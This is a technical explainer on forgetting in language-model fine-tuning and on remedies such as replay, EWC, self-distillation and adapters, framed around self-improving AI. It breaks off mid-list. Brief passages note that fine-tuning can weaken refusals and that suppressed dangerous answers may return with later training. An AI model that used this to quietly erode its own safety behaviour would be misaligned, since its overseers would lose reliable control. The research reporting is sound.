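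Training can also weaken a model's safety behavior unintentionally. In experiments by Thede and colleagues, DPO on legal data reduced refusal of unsafe requests by about 1% for Qwen and 7% for Llama. Some models also became less helpful. After instruction fine-tuning, Gemma's willingness to attempt requests with missing details fell by 55%, and it increasingly refused them instead. A self-improving system that trained itself to be a better researcher could therefore change its safety behavior in either direction without any change in its scores on research tests.

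### Is the knowledge erased or only harder to reach?

Safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples, so it would be odd if ten examples could erase everything it taught. To test this, Zheng and colleagues tried to restore the damaged model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals written by the original model. Its safety score rose from 0% to about 99%. Ten examples can't teach a model to recognize every kind of harmful request, so most of what the model had learned from safety training must have survived.

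They then ran a more controlled experiment with invented biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used to measure capacity. A model first learned facts about 100,000 people and practiced answering questions about them. It then trained on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To see whether the facts were gone, the researchers took copies of the model at different points, briefly retrained them on questions about half of the original data, and tested them on the other half. The retraining didn't include the test answers, so correct answers had to come from knowledge that had survived. Copies taken after those first 150 steps still scored nearly 100% once retrained. Copies taken at the end of training on the new people scored 96%, while the model without retraining scored about 20%.

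Zheng and colleagues argue that performance on a task depends on both the underlying knowledge and the ability to apply it, and that early training on new material mainly disrupts the ability to apply it. They call this spurious forgetting. Lampinen points to similar evidence from other networks, where the early layers often preserve information about old tasks and most of the interference occurs in the layers that turn it into an answer.

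Some of the losses in the earlier measurements look like this too. Harmon and colleagues read answers from models that had specialized in coding and found correct answers inside Python code, where the grading software could miss them. Other models replied with a number when the test asked for a letter. In *CapTrack*, instruction fine-tuning reduced Llama's instruction-following by 13.5%, but a later round of DPO shrank the loss to 1.7%. This suggests the model still had the ability, since otherwise it would have needed to learn it again.

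Hidden knowledge is still lost in practice until someone restores access to it. A self-improving system would have to notice the loss and find suitable examples to repair it. But such repairs can require few resources, and losses that a system can reverse between rounds need not build up.

The same evidence suggests that fine-tuning a model to stop giving dangerous answers may leave the dangerous knowledge in place, and that later training may bring those answers back.

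### How hidden knowledge wears away

Two studies from late 2026 explain how access to knowledge can disappear so quickly, and both find a slower process that does destroy it.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small transformer on facts about two groups of invented people. Each group had its own lists of possible answers. For example, people in group A came from one list of cities and people in group B from another. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from group B's lists. The model's recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on group A, and then slowly declined.

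The collapse happens because the model represents all questions about hometowns similarly. At first, every new fact pushes the model toward group B's cities, which shifts the representation of every hometown question in the same direction. The model can no longer produce group A's answers, but the differences between its representations of the people in group A are nearly intact.

The recovery depends on normalization, a standard component of transformers that keeps the overall size of a representation fixed. As the shared shift grows, the part of the representation that distinguishes one person from another shrinks. Learning the individual new facts eventually requires that part, so training reverses the shift. Meanwhile, small changes to the individual old facts accumulate. When the researchers subtracted the shared shift, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

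The researchers found the same kind of collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. Old facts became accessible again after the model learned random facts about invented people, but not when it learned which companies made various real products. The type of product helps predict the type of manufacturer, so the shared shift remained useful and training never reversed it. The researchers could still restore most of the old facts by removing the single strongest direction of change from each updated weight matrix, though this also reduced recall of the new facts. The explanation has not yet been tested on larger models.

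In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), Luo, Lee and colleagues pretrained small transformers on an artificial language with a known grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their own output. But when those rules appeared in a text, the models could still interpret them and predict what came next. This ability began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training.

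The researchers attribute the slow loss to random drift. Each training step uses a small sample of data, so it moves the weights partly in a useful direction and partly at random. After $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each step, the two kinds of movement add up differently:

$$\text{steady movement} \propto \eta\, t \qquad\qquad \text{random movement} \propto \eta\sqrt{t}$$

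The time needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ for steady movement and $1/\eta^2$ for random movement. The experiments matched both predictions. When the learning rate was cut to a third, the rules took three times as long to disappear from the output, and the underlying representations took about nine times as long to disappear.

A similar sequence appeared in a small model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing good French within the first 100 steps, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after step 100. The model recovered French immediately if French text returned to the training data before that step, but relearned it much less easily afterward.

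The number of steps will differ for larger models and other kinds of training, and Luo, Lee and colleagues saw the fast change in behavior separate from the slow loss in only some of their tests on existing coding models. In the artificial language, however, pulling the weights toward their original values could prevent the slow loss without stopping the fast change. Without such protection, a model that updates the same weights round after round is more exposed to drift than one fine-tuned once, briefly, because the random changes accumulate.

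## Do models forget because they are full?

Marek and colleagues penalized models for changing their old answers, to distinguish interference from a lack of capacity. If the penalty prevents forgetting, the model had enough capacity. If the model can still learn new material only by forgetting old material, it has probably run out of capacity.

### How replay holds old answers in place

Marek and colleagues added a second term to the usual training error:

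$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{downstream}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

The first term is the error on the new data. The second measures how much the model's behavior on old text has changed, and $\lambda$ sets how much that change counts.

To compute the second term, the researchers freeze a copy of the model before fine-tuning starts. The frozen copy and the model in training read the same old text, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the copy gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the model in training gives it $q(v)$, the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

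$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Identical predictions give a divergence of zero. Suppose that after "The largest city in France is", the copy gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 10%. If fine-tuning shifts the model to 50% for each, the divergence rises to 0.37 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Minimizing the penalty pushes "Paris" back toward 90%. The penalty lets the weights change freely as long as the predictions on old text stay the same. In the earlier example with two weights, such a penalty would steer training on the second task toward the setting that solves both.

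This method needs old text, and most developers don't publish their pretraining data. But a language model can generate a substitute, because text sampled from it resembles the text it learned from. For samples $x$ that come from the frozen copy, the divergence splits into two parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log q(x)]$$

The first part doesn't depend on the model in training, so minimizing the divergence means making the copy's text as probable as possible, which is what ordinary training on that text does. The two methods have the same goal on average, but the KL penalty is less noisy because it uses the copy's probabilities for all tokens instead of treating each sampled token as the only right answer.

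### What self-generated replay can prevent

In the simplest experiment, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in a row: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition that keeps only the last three digits. With standard training, each new task destroyed the model's accuracy on the earlier ones. When the researchers froze a copy of the model before each new task and mixed the copy's generated examples of earlier tasks into training, this eliminated the forgetting without any stored data.

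The method also worked on ordinary text. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of general web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Standard fine-tuning improved its mathematics but made its predictions of general text worse. The KL penalty prevented most of that damage. Generated text worked about as well as real pretraining data.

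Their largest test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion parameters that had already been trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that starts a document. The model produced text much like pretraining data, including the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and Python code.

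Standard fine-tuning lowered Llama's average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty almost entirely prevented this, whether the replay text came from Llama or from the public training data of another model, OLMo 3. Ordinary next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because Llama had to learn a second unfamiliar body of text.

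### Where replay fails

Marek and colleagues then looked for a model too full for replay to help. They pretrained two versions of a 6-million-parameter model, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000 (about 100 billion tokens in total). At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a model this size can store at most 3 megabytes. They then trained both versions on Spanish, with a KL penalty to protect what the models had already learned.

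The version with less pretraining improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the version with more pretraining could not. For the latter, changing $\lambda$ changed which language suffered, but one did at every value.

Two other comparisons fit the same explanation. Longer pretraining led to more forgetting in models of the same size, and larger models forgot less than smaller ones trained to the same English score. Under a weak penalty, every model reached the target score in Spanish, but with severe forgetting. Under a strong penalty, the small and heavily trained models failed to reach it even after 100 passes through the data. This failure is the best evidence of a capacity limit, because the strong penalty ruled out solutions that overwrote English and training found no others.

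Self-generated replay nearly eliminates forgetting while a model has spare capacity, but stops working as the model nears its capacity. In a wider set of runs on mathematics, adding replay reduced forgetting much more than making the model larger did. Most forgetting in those runs therefore came from training without replay rather than from a lack of capacity.

A lower learning rate during fine-tuning also reduced forgetting, with diminishing returns, but halving the rate doubled the number of training steps. Replay saved time by allowing a high rate without the usual forgetting. Among models of the same size pretrained to the same English score, those pretrained at a higher learning rate forgot less, which is harder to explain by capacity.

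These results have important limits. Most of the experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer, and most added only one new task. The researchers also inferred how full a model was from its size, training length and pretraining score instead of measuring the information in its weights.

Replay may work less well for a self-improving system, which would have to absorb many new lessons in a row. *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning* (2025) describes models of 8 million and 134 million parameters that trained on a series of text collections of about 50 billion tokens each, including code, scientific papers and books. Even with replay, the smaller model forgot more as new collections arrived. That model had very little capacity for so much text, so its results don't show what would happen to a large model over many rounds.

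### Is an overtrained model full or fragile?

If models forget because they fill up, longer pretraining should make them worse starting points for fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports such an effect in OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model saved at different stages of pretraining. The base model kept improving as pretraining continued, but after instruction tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token copy on several standard tests. It did about as well as a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining had brought no lasting benefit. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

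A second experiment casts doubt on the idea that new knowledge was displacing old. Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights of small models. Noise contains nothing to learn and so needs no storage, yet the same amount did more damage to models with longer pretraining, because the longer training had made them more fragile.

A model might be fragile because it is full. Storing more in the same weights could require finer distinctions between their values, which noise would easily destroy. To test whether fullness is the whole explanation, we need models of the same size, trained on the same amount of data, that differ in fragility.

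Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) produced such models in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. Their method uses the idea of a loss landscape, in which each setting of the weights is a location and the model's error is the height. Pretraining ends near the bottom of a valley. Fine-tuning then moves the weights a short distance, and in a steep-sided valley even a short move raises the error on old data. For small moves,

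$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times (\text{distance moved})^2 \times \text{curvature}$$

where curvature measures how steeply the valley bends in the direction of the move. The technique, sharpness-aware minimization, looks for wide valleys. At each step it first shifts the weights in the direction that raises the error most, then uses the gradient at that worse point to update the original weights.

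The researchers pretrained models of 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 tokens per parameter, and then fine-tuned them on computer code. At the same score on code, the error on general text rose by 0.5 after standard pretraining and by 0.1 after sharpness-aware pretraining. The advantage remained when the researchers compared models with the same pretraining score, so the sharpness-aware models didn't forget less simply because they had learned less.

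They also applied the technique briefly to a billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. This reduced forgetting by 31% when the model was later fine-tuned on one set of mathematics problems, 22% on another and 35% on instruction data, but did not reduce it at all on music. If these models had forgotten only because they were full, changing the training method would not have helped this much.

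The learning rate may explain how the valleys become steep. Developers usually lower it toward the end of pretraining. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) examined saved copies of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The model's sensitivity to noise stayed level for most of pretraining, then surged when its developers cut the learning rate. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the model had been slowly filling up, the increase should have been more gradual. Rofin and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational. The learning rate also can't be the only cause, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero for every model in their controlled experiments, and the models with longer training were still more fragile.

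Weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights toward zero at each step, also matters. The usual value is 0.1, but Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that higher values helped models of up to 4 billion parameters learn more from fine-tuning. For a billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave the best results before fine-tuning and 0.3 the best results afterward.

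The most direct evidence on whether OLMo-1B was full comes from *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which repeated the overtraining experiment with two gentler ways of fine-tuning. One mixed in pretraining examples throughout, and the other moved gradually from the old training goal to the new one. Each method reduced the damage from long pretraining, and the model still learned its new task well. A full model could not have done both, so OLMo-1B probably had spare capacity, at least for instruction tuning, even at up to 3,000 tokens per parameter.

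### Storage that goes unused

A network can also have trouble learning because it uses too little of its capacity. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) give evidence of this in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*. Much of a transformer's factual knowledge seems to be stored in its feed-forward layers. Each layer contains thousands of vectors and adds them together in different proportions for each token. Knowledge entropy measures how evenly a model draws on these vectors, so it is low when a few of them make up most of the sum.

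In OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, knowledge entropy fell steadily during pretraining. Kim and colleagues took copies from different stages and trained them on medical abstracts mixed with 130 passages about fictional subjects. Later copies learned less of the fiction, and their scores on general tests fell more. Across the copies, knowledge entropy correlated with learning at 0.94 and with forgetting at −0.96. Copies from about halfway through pretraining had the best combination of old and new knowledge after this training.

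Kim and colleagues suggest that a model relying on few vectors must keep overwriting them. To test this, they strengthened the least active half of the vectors in the fully pretrained model. It then learned more and forgot less, though it still did worse than a copy from halfway through pretraining with similar knowledge entropy. So part of the problem was storage the model had stopped using. The falling learning rate, which was lowest when the last copies were saved, may account for some of the rest.

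### When a network stops learning

Neural networks can also become less able to learn new things after long training, which is called loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting because it can happen even if the network can still train on all its old tasks. The standard demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), published in *Nature*.

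In one experiment, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of image, such as cats and houses, then moved on to a new pair, and continued for thousands of pairs. The tasks did not get harder on average. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. In another experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that is also widely used to train language models on human feedback. The ant improved for about 3 million steps of training and then collapsed, although its surroundings had not changed. After 20 million steps, it failed at every attempt.

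In the failing networks, many units had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active, and others had become nearly identical. The networks had plenty of units but no longer used them well.

Dohare and colleagues proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation, which occasionally resets the least useful units to random values. In one network, it replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 training steps. A new unit's outgoing connections start at zero, so adding it doesn't change the network's output. The algorithm also protects the new unit from replacement until it has had time to learn. With this change, the networks kept learning for as long as the researchers tested them. Keeping the weights small also helped in many cases.

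These were small networks that classified images or controlled simulated robots. In 2026, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge tested language models in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained transformers of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and threw the copy away.

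In the larger models, practice in other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn, but every model eventually began to learn it more slowly. The slowdown started after the first cycle in the smallest models and after the seventh in one with 83 million parameters. The effect was small, and differences between the languages often hid it. The learning rate stayed constant after a brief warm-up in each task, so the learning-rate cuts that seemed to make SmolLM3 fragile can't explain the slowdown. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when the researchers mixed all eight languages together, which is closer to normal pretraining.

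For a model with $P$ parameters, not counting the embedding table, the decline began after about

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \times P^{0.83}$$

tasks of 5 billion tokens each. The exponent is below 1, so a model ten times larger can train on only about seven times as much text before it starts to lose plasticity. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion parameters and 9 trillion for 7 billion. For a trillion parameters it gives roughly 540 trillion tokens, but that applies the formula to a model 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment.

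Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single cause for the loss of plasticity. In a model with 53 million parameters, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. But dormancy stopped rising early in a model with 12 million parameters, even though the model kept losing plasticity.

They did not test continual backpropagation on their models. *FIRE* (2026) tested a different way of reinitializing weights during continued pretraining of a language model. The method restored some ability to learn while preserving earlier knowledge, but resetting the whole network worked poorly.

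### How close are frontier models to saturation?

The number of training tokens per parameter is the best public indicator of how full a model is, although it is a crude one. The experiments so far cover a wide range:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million parameters | 20 | Learned Spanish without losing English |
| OLMo, 7 billion | about 430 | No overtraining found |
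| OLMo, 1 billion | about 2,500 | Overtraining began, but replay reduced the damage |
| 6 million parameters | 17,000 | Could not learn Spanish without losing English |

Llama-3-8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, which is below the ratio at which Springer and colleagues saw overtraining in OLMo-1B. Some small models were trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, well above the ratio at which replay failed.

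The largest models are probably much further from saturation. A trillion-parameter model would need 17 quadrillion tokens to reach 17,000 per parameter, and CulturaX, the collection of web text in 167 languages that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues drew on, contains 6.3 trillion tokens. The comparison is imprecise because a model can train on the same text repeatedly, and nobody has shown that large and small models fill up at the same ratio. Still, the gap is so large that such a model could be nearly full only if the ratio were a very poor guide.

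Results from larger models are consistent with this but don't prove it. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) measured forgetting in Pythia, a family of open models of many sizes, after training on Korean without replay. In the model with 160 million parameters, the error on old text rose by 3.1 nats, so the model typically gave the correct next token about 1/22 of its earlier probability. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the error rose by 0.10 nats, which lowers the probability by about 10%. But the larger models had also seen fewer tokens per parameter, so we can't tell whether size or lighter training protected them. Even the largest model forgot more with longer training. Its forgetting rose from 0.044 to 0.076 nats when the Korean training was quadrupled in a run at a lower learning rate.

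Other experiments found no benefit from size. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off between learning to answer science questions and keeping earlier abilities. Results from Thede and colleagues also suggest that size doesn't help. Larger models may still have more room, since training that does nothing to protect earlier abilities can cause forgetting at any size.

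Saturation matters most for self-improving AI if the system doing the research is small. A developer who wants to run many thousands of copies of an AI researcher has a reason to use a small, cheap model and train it for a long time. That model would have less room to learn from its own discoveries than a larger one.

Developers rarely publish the parameter and token counts of their best models, so outsiders can't calculate even the crude ratio. Developers could run a better test by fine-tuning a model on new material, with a strong KL penalty for changing its old predictions, and checking whether it learns the material as well as it does without the penalty. If it does, it has room for that material, but if it falls short even with a low learning rate and plenty of training, it is probably close to full.

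## Which methods let a model learn without forgetting?

Self-generated replay is one of several ways to limit forgetting. Some methods restrict how the existing weights change, and others add new weights. A self-improving system that updates its weights in place would need a method that works for many rounds, but most experiments add only one to four new tasks.

### Protecting important weights

One approach is to make the weights that matter most for old tasks harder to change. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in 2017. Once a model has learned a task, EWC estimates how important each weight is to it. Training on the next task then adds a penalty to the usual error:

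$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the current value of a weight and $\theta_i^*$ is its value after the old task. $F_i$ is its Fisher information, which is high if a small change in the weight would greatly change the model's predictions. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the pull is stronger for important weights and for weights that have moved further.

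The earlier model with two weights shows a weakness of this method. Task A requires an output of 2 for the input (1, 1), and the weights (1, 1) solve it. Both weights affect that output equally, so $F = (1, 1)$. Task B requires an output of 0 for the input (1, 0). With $\lambda = 1$ and half the squared error on B as the training error, EWC minimizes

$$\tfrac12 w_1^2+\tfrac12\left[(w_1-1)^2+(w_2-1)^2\right]$$

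At the minimum, $w = (0.5, 1)$, the model outputs 1.5 on A and 0.5 on B, so it misses each target by 0.5. That is half the error it would make on either task after learning only the other. Changing $\lambda$ shifts error from one task to the other, but the two errors always add up to 1. Replay finds $(0, 2)$, which solves both tasks.

EWC misses this solution because it penalizes the change in each weight separately. Lowering $w_1$ does not harm A if $w_2$ rises by the same amount, but the penalty grows with both changes. A version that recorded how pairs of weights compensate for each other would find (0, 2). But a billion weights form about 500 million billion pairs, far too many to store.

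Experiments also suggest that weight changes predict forgetting poorly, since large changes sometimes did no harm and small ones sometimes did. In a small image-recognition network, *RL's Razor* found that weight changes scaled by Fisher information explained 58% of the variation in forgetting, while changes in the network's answers explained 96%.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) tested EWC on Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, which had to sort text into categories that arrived over time. Here too, EWC did relatively poorly, with lower accuracy than the researchers' own method on all three datasets. Its main extra requirement is memory, since it stores an old value and an importance score for every weight.

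### How much old data does replay need?

Replay avoids EWC's problem because old examples show directly whether a change harms old answers. If developers still have the pretraining data, they can mix some of it into the fine-tuning data instead of having the model generate a substitute.

Mixing a small amount of pretraining text into the new training data may be enough to limit forgetting. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including emails, court documents and mathematics. Across 1,500 runs, they varied the model size, the amount of new text and the share of pretraining text in the mixture, from none to 5%. A 1% share prevented most of the forgetting without hurting performance on the new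 text. In one run, that was about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text.

The researchers fitted a formula for how much the error on old text rises:

$$\text{forgetting} \approx A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}}+E$$

$D$ is the number of new tokens available, $N$ the number of parameters and $p$ the share of old text. The other values depend on the kind of new text. Replay reduces forgetting as much as multiplying $N$ by $1 + Bp$ would. For mathematics, which differs greatly from web text, $B$ is about 9,100. Mixing in 1% old text then has the same effect as making the model 92 times larger, and cuts the first term by about 96%. For English Wikipedia, $B$ is only 287, and the same share of old text cuts the term by about half.

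Bethune and colleagues explain the formula by arguing that a model divides its parameters between old and new material, and that small models have too few for both. But replay adds no parameters, so a benefit this large suggests that much of the forgetting came from interference rather than limited capacity, as Marek and colleagues found in their experiments.

Even with 1% old text mixed in, some small models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress when trained on scientific papers. Forgetting was worst when small models trained on large amounts of new text. Progress late in pretraining is slow, so a modest rise in error can cancel out a long stretch of training.

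Replay can also help a model learn the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Adding the right amount of general web text improved results as much as multiplying the amount of new data by up to 1.87. In Llama models with 8 billion parameters, replay raised accuracy by up to 4.5% on web navigation and 2% on questions in Basque. They suggest that old data makes the first steps of fine-tuning more stable and keeps the model from fitting the quirks of a small dataset. They measured performance only on the new tasks, so these results don't show how much the models forgot.

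If a fraction $p$ of the training examples are old, covering the same new material takes $1/(1-p)$ times as many steps. A share of 1% adds about 1% to the training time, and a share of 50% doubles it. The old examples also need to be varied. When Bethune and colleagues repeated a small set of them many times, the model overfitted to that set and forgot more of the rest of the old data.

A self-improving system could keep all its old training data, since text takes little space to store. But Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, so it is less clear whether a 1% share of old data would still be enough if it had to cover hundreds of earlier rounds of fine-tuning as well as pretraining.

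### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning that the model learns from outputs it has just produced. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to imitate answers that people or other models wrote.

*RL's Razor* trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. The researchers tried dozens of settings for each training method to compare models with similar scores on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the average score on six older benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. A robot-control model with 7 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

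The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the *new* task had moved from its original ones. The researchers measured this shift with the KL divergence, which Marek and colleagues used to limit changes in a model's predictions on old text. The divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in the image network. Developers can therefore estimate forgetting during training without any old data.

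A simple example shows why on-policy training keeps the divergence small. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%, and both A and B are correct. The smallest change that makes it always right is to drop C and keep A and B in proportion, which gives A 86% and B 14%, a divergence of 0.36 nats from the original model. If the model instead learns by imitating examples that all happen to use B, it ends up answering B 100% of the time. This also solves the task, but the divergence is 2.3 nats, more than six times as large.

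Reinforcement learning tends to change the model less because it adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives. The researchers proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a standard form of reinforcement learning converges to the correct solution closest to the starting model.

Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning also usually teaches the model to avoid wrong answers. To check whether this explained the reduced forgetting, the researchers tested a version that used only correct attempts, and it caused as little forgetting as the full method. An imitation method that also used wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In the image network, supervised training on examples chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore comes from the choice of examples, which supervised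 training can also use to reduce forgetting.

Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to score answers and enough computing power to generate many attempts. It works well for improving a skill the model partly has. But it can't strengthen an answer the model never gives, so it is a poor way to teach the model about an event that happened after pretraining.

### Learning from a better-informed copy

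Self-distillation lets a model learn new material from its own outputs. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question together with an expert's answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves the student's probability for each token toward the teacher's. The student gradually learns to respond as the teacher does without seeing the expert's answer.

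This works because seeing an example can greatly improve a model's answers without changing their style much. On a test of choosing software tools, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was right 42% of the time without examples and 100% with them. The teacher's answers differed from the original model's by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for those of a model trained by ordinary imitation.

Shenfeld and colleagues then taught the model about natural disasters that happened in 2025, too recently to be in its pretraining data. After self-distillation, it got every detail right on 89% of questions, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On questions that required the new facts but didn't mention them directly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98% after self-distillation and 80% after supervised fine-tuning. A model that could read the right article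 while answering scored 91% on the first set of questions and 100% on the second.

The researchers also trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning, one after another. With self-distillation, the model learned each new skill while keeping the earlier ones, whereas with supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training on the next began.

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. How well it works depends on how well the model learns from examples in its context. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with supervised fine-tuning, while a 7-billion-parameter model did four points better and a 14-billion-parameter model seven points better. The method had trouble teaching models to write out their reasoning if they didn't already do so, because that requires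 a large change in behavior.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some forgetting remains with self-distillation. They didn't compare it with supervised fine-tuning that included replay. Mixing a little old data into the fine-tuning set might achieve some of the same benefit with less compute.

### Giving new material its own weights

EWC, replay and on-policy training leave the number of weights unchanged. Other methods freeze the existing weights and add new ones for the new material.

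The most common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes it and adds the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Only these two matrices change during training, and together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. Removing them, which are together called an adapter, restores the original model exactly.

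Even when the original weights are frozen, an active adapter can change the model's answers on old tasks, because it affects the response to every input. If the system keeps updating a single adapter, new lessons can also overwrite old ones in it. A developer can avoid this by training a separate adapter for each task and having software choose the relevant one for each question. But the software has to choose correctly, and lessons in one adapter are unavailable while the system uses another.

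Small adapters also limit what a model can learn. Transformer compares them to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but could hardly turn it into a motorcycle repair manual. Bethune and colleagues cite research showing that training adapters usually fits new data less well than training all the weights.

Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, add many more weights to a model by copying the units inside its transformer feed-forward layers. They then halve the outgoing weights of both the original units and the copies. Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 4, so it contributes 12 to the next step. After copying, the two units each contribute 3 × 2 = 6, and the total is still 12. The larger model therefore starts out behaving exactly like the original. Training then changes only the copies.

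The researchers tested this on a Gemma model with a billion parameters. It learned to translate, answer science questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another at least as well as it did with full fine-tuning. Its score on an older test of common sense changed by no more than about 2 percentage points, whereas full fine-tuning on translation or the sentence task reduced that score almost to zero. Guessing between the test's two possible answers would score about 50%, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped answering in the expected form, and some of its common sense may have survived.

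Growing the model does not fully protect its old behavior either. The frozen units supply only half of each layer's original output, and the trainable copies supply the rest. In mathematics, the best results came from training some of the original weights along with the copies, and old performance gradually declined as the researchers expanded more layers this way.

Copying every layer's units adds about 60% more parameters. Expanding only the nine or ten most relevant layers adds about 30% and works about as well. Adila and colleagues taught each model one new task. If every task added another 30% of the original size, a model would be four times as large after ten tasks. It would also need more computation for every token, because the new units are always active.

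### Fast and slow memory

Google's Nested Learning adds kinds of memory that fall between a transformer's short-lived context and its frozen weights. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a model with a series of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates. A fast block might update every thousand steps and a slow one every ten thousand. The fast block can absorb recent material while the slow block preserves older knowledge, much as the hippocampus and neocortex do in the brain.

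The researchers built a model called Hope on this principle. It did better than standard transformers on general language tests, and better than several other designs at finding information in long texts. Their announcement gives no scores for learning one task after another. The Hope models had 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The AI researcher Chris Paxton said the approach still seemed far from useful on anything more than toy tasks.

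Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was also unimpressed. Liu told Transformer that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less." People still had to prepare the data and decide which parts of the model to update and when. Liu thinks a system that learned at a human level would have to gather its own data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

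Later work by some of the same Google researchers partly supports the objection about forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues write that moving knowledge from fast blocks to slow ones can postpone forgetting but uses the same limited capacity. The slow blocks must eventually update too, and new material can then overwrite what they hold.

### How the Sleep method works

To address this, Behrouz and colleagues alternate between periods when the model takes in new data and periods of "sleep", when it processes what it has learned. Before a fast block updates, the system saves its knowledge in new weights:

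1. The system calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It unlocks a small new expert in the next slower block. Like a LoRA adapter, the expert consists of two thin matrices.
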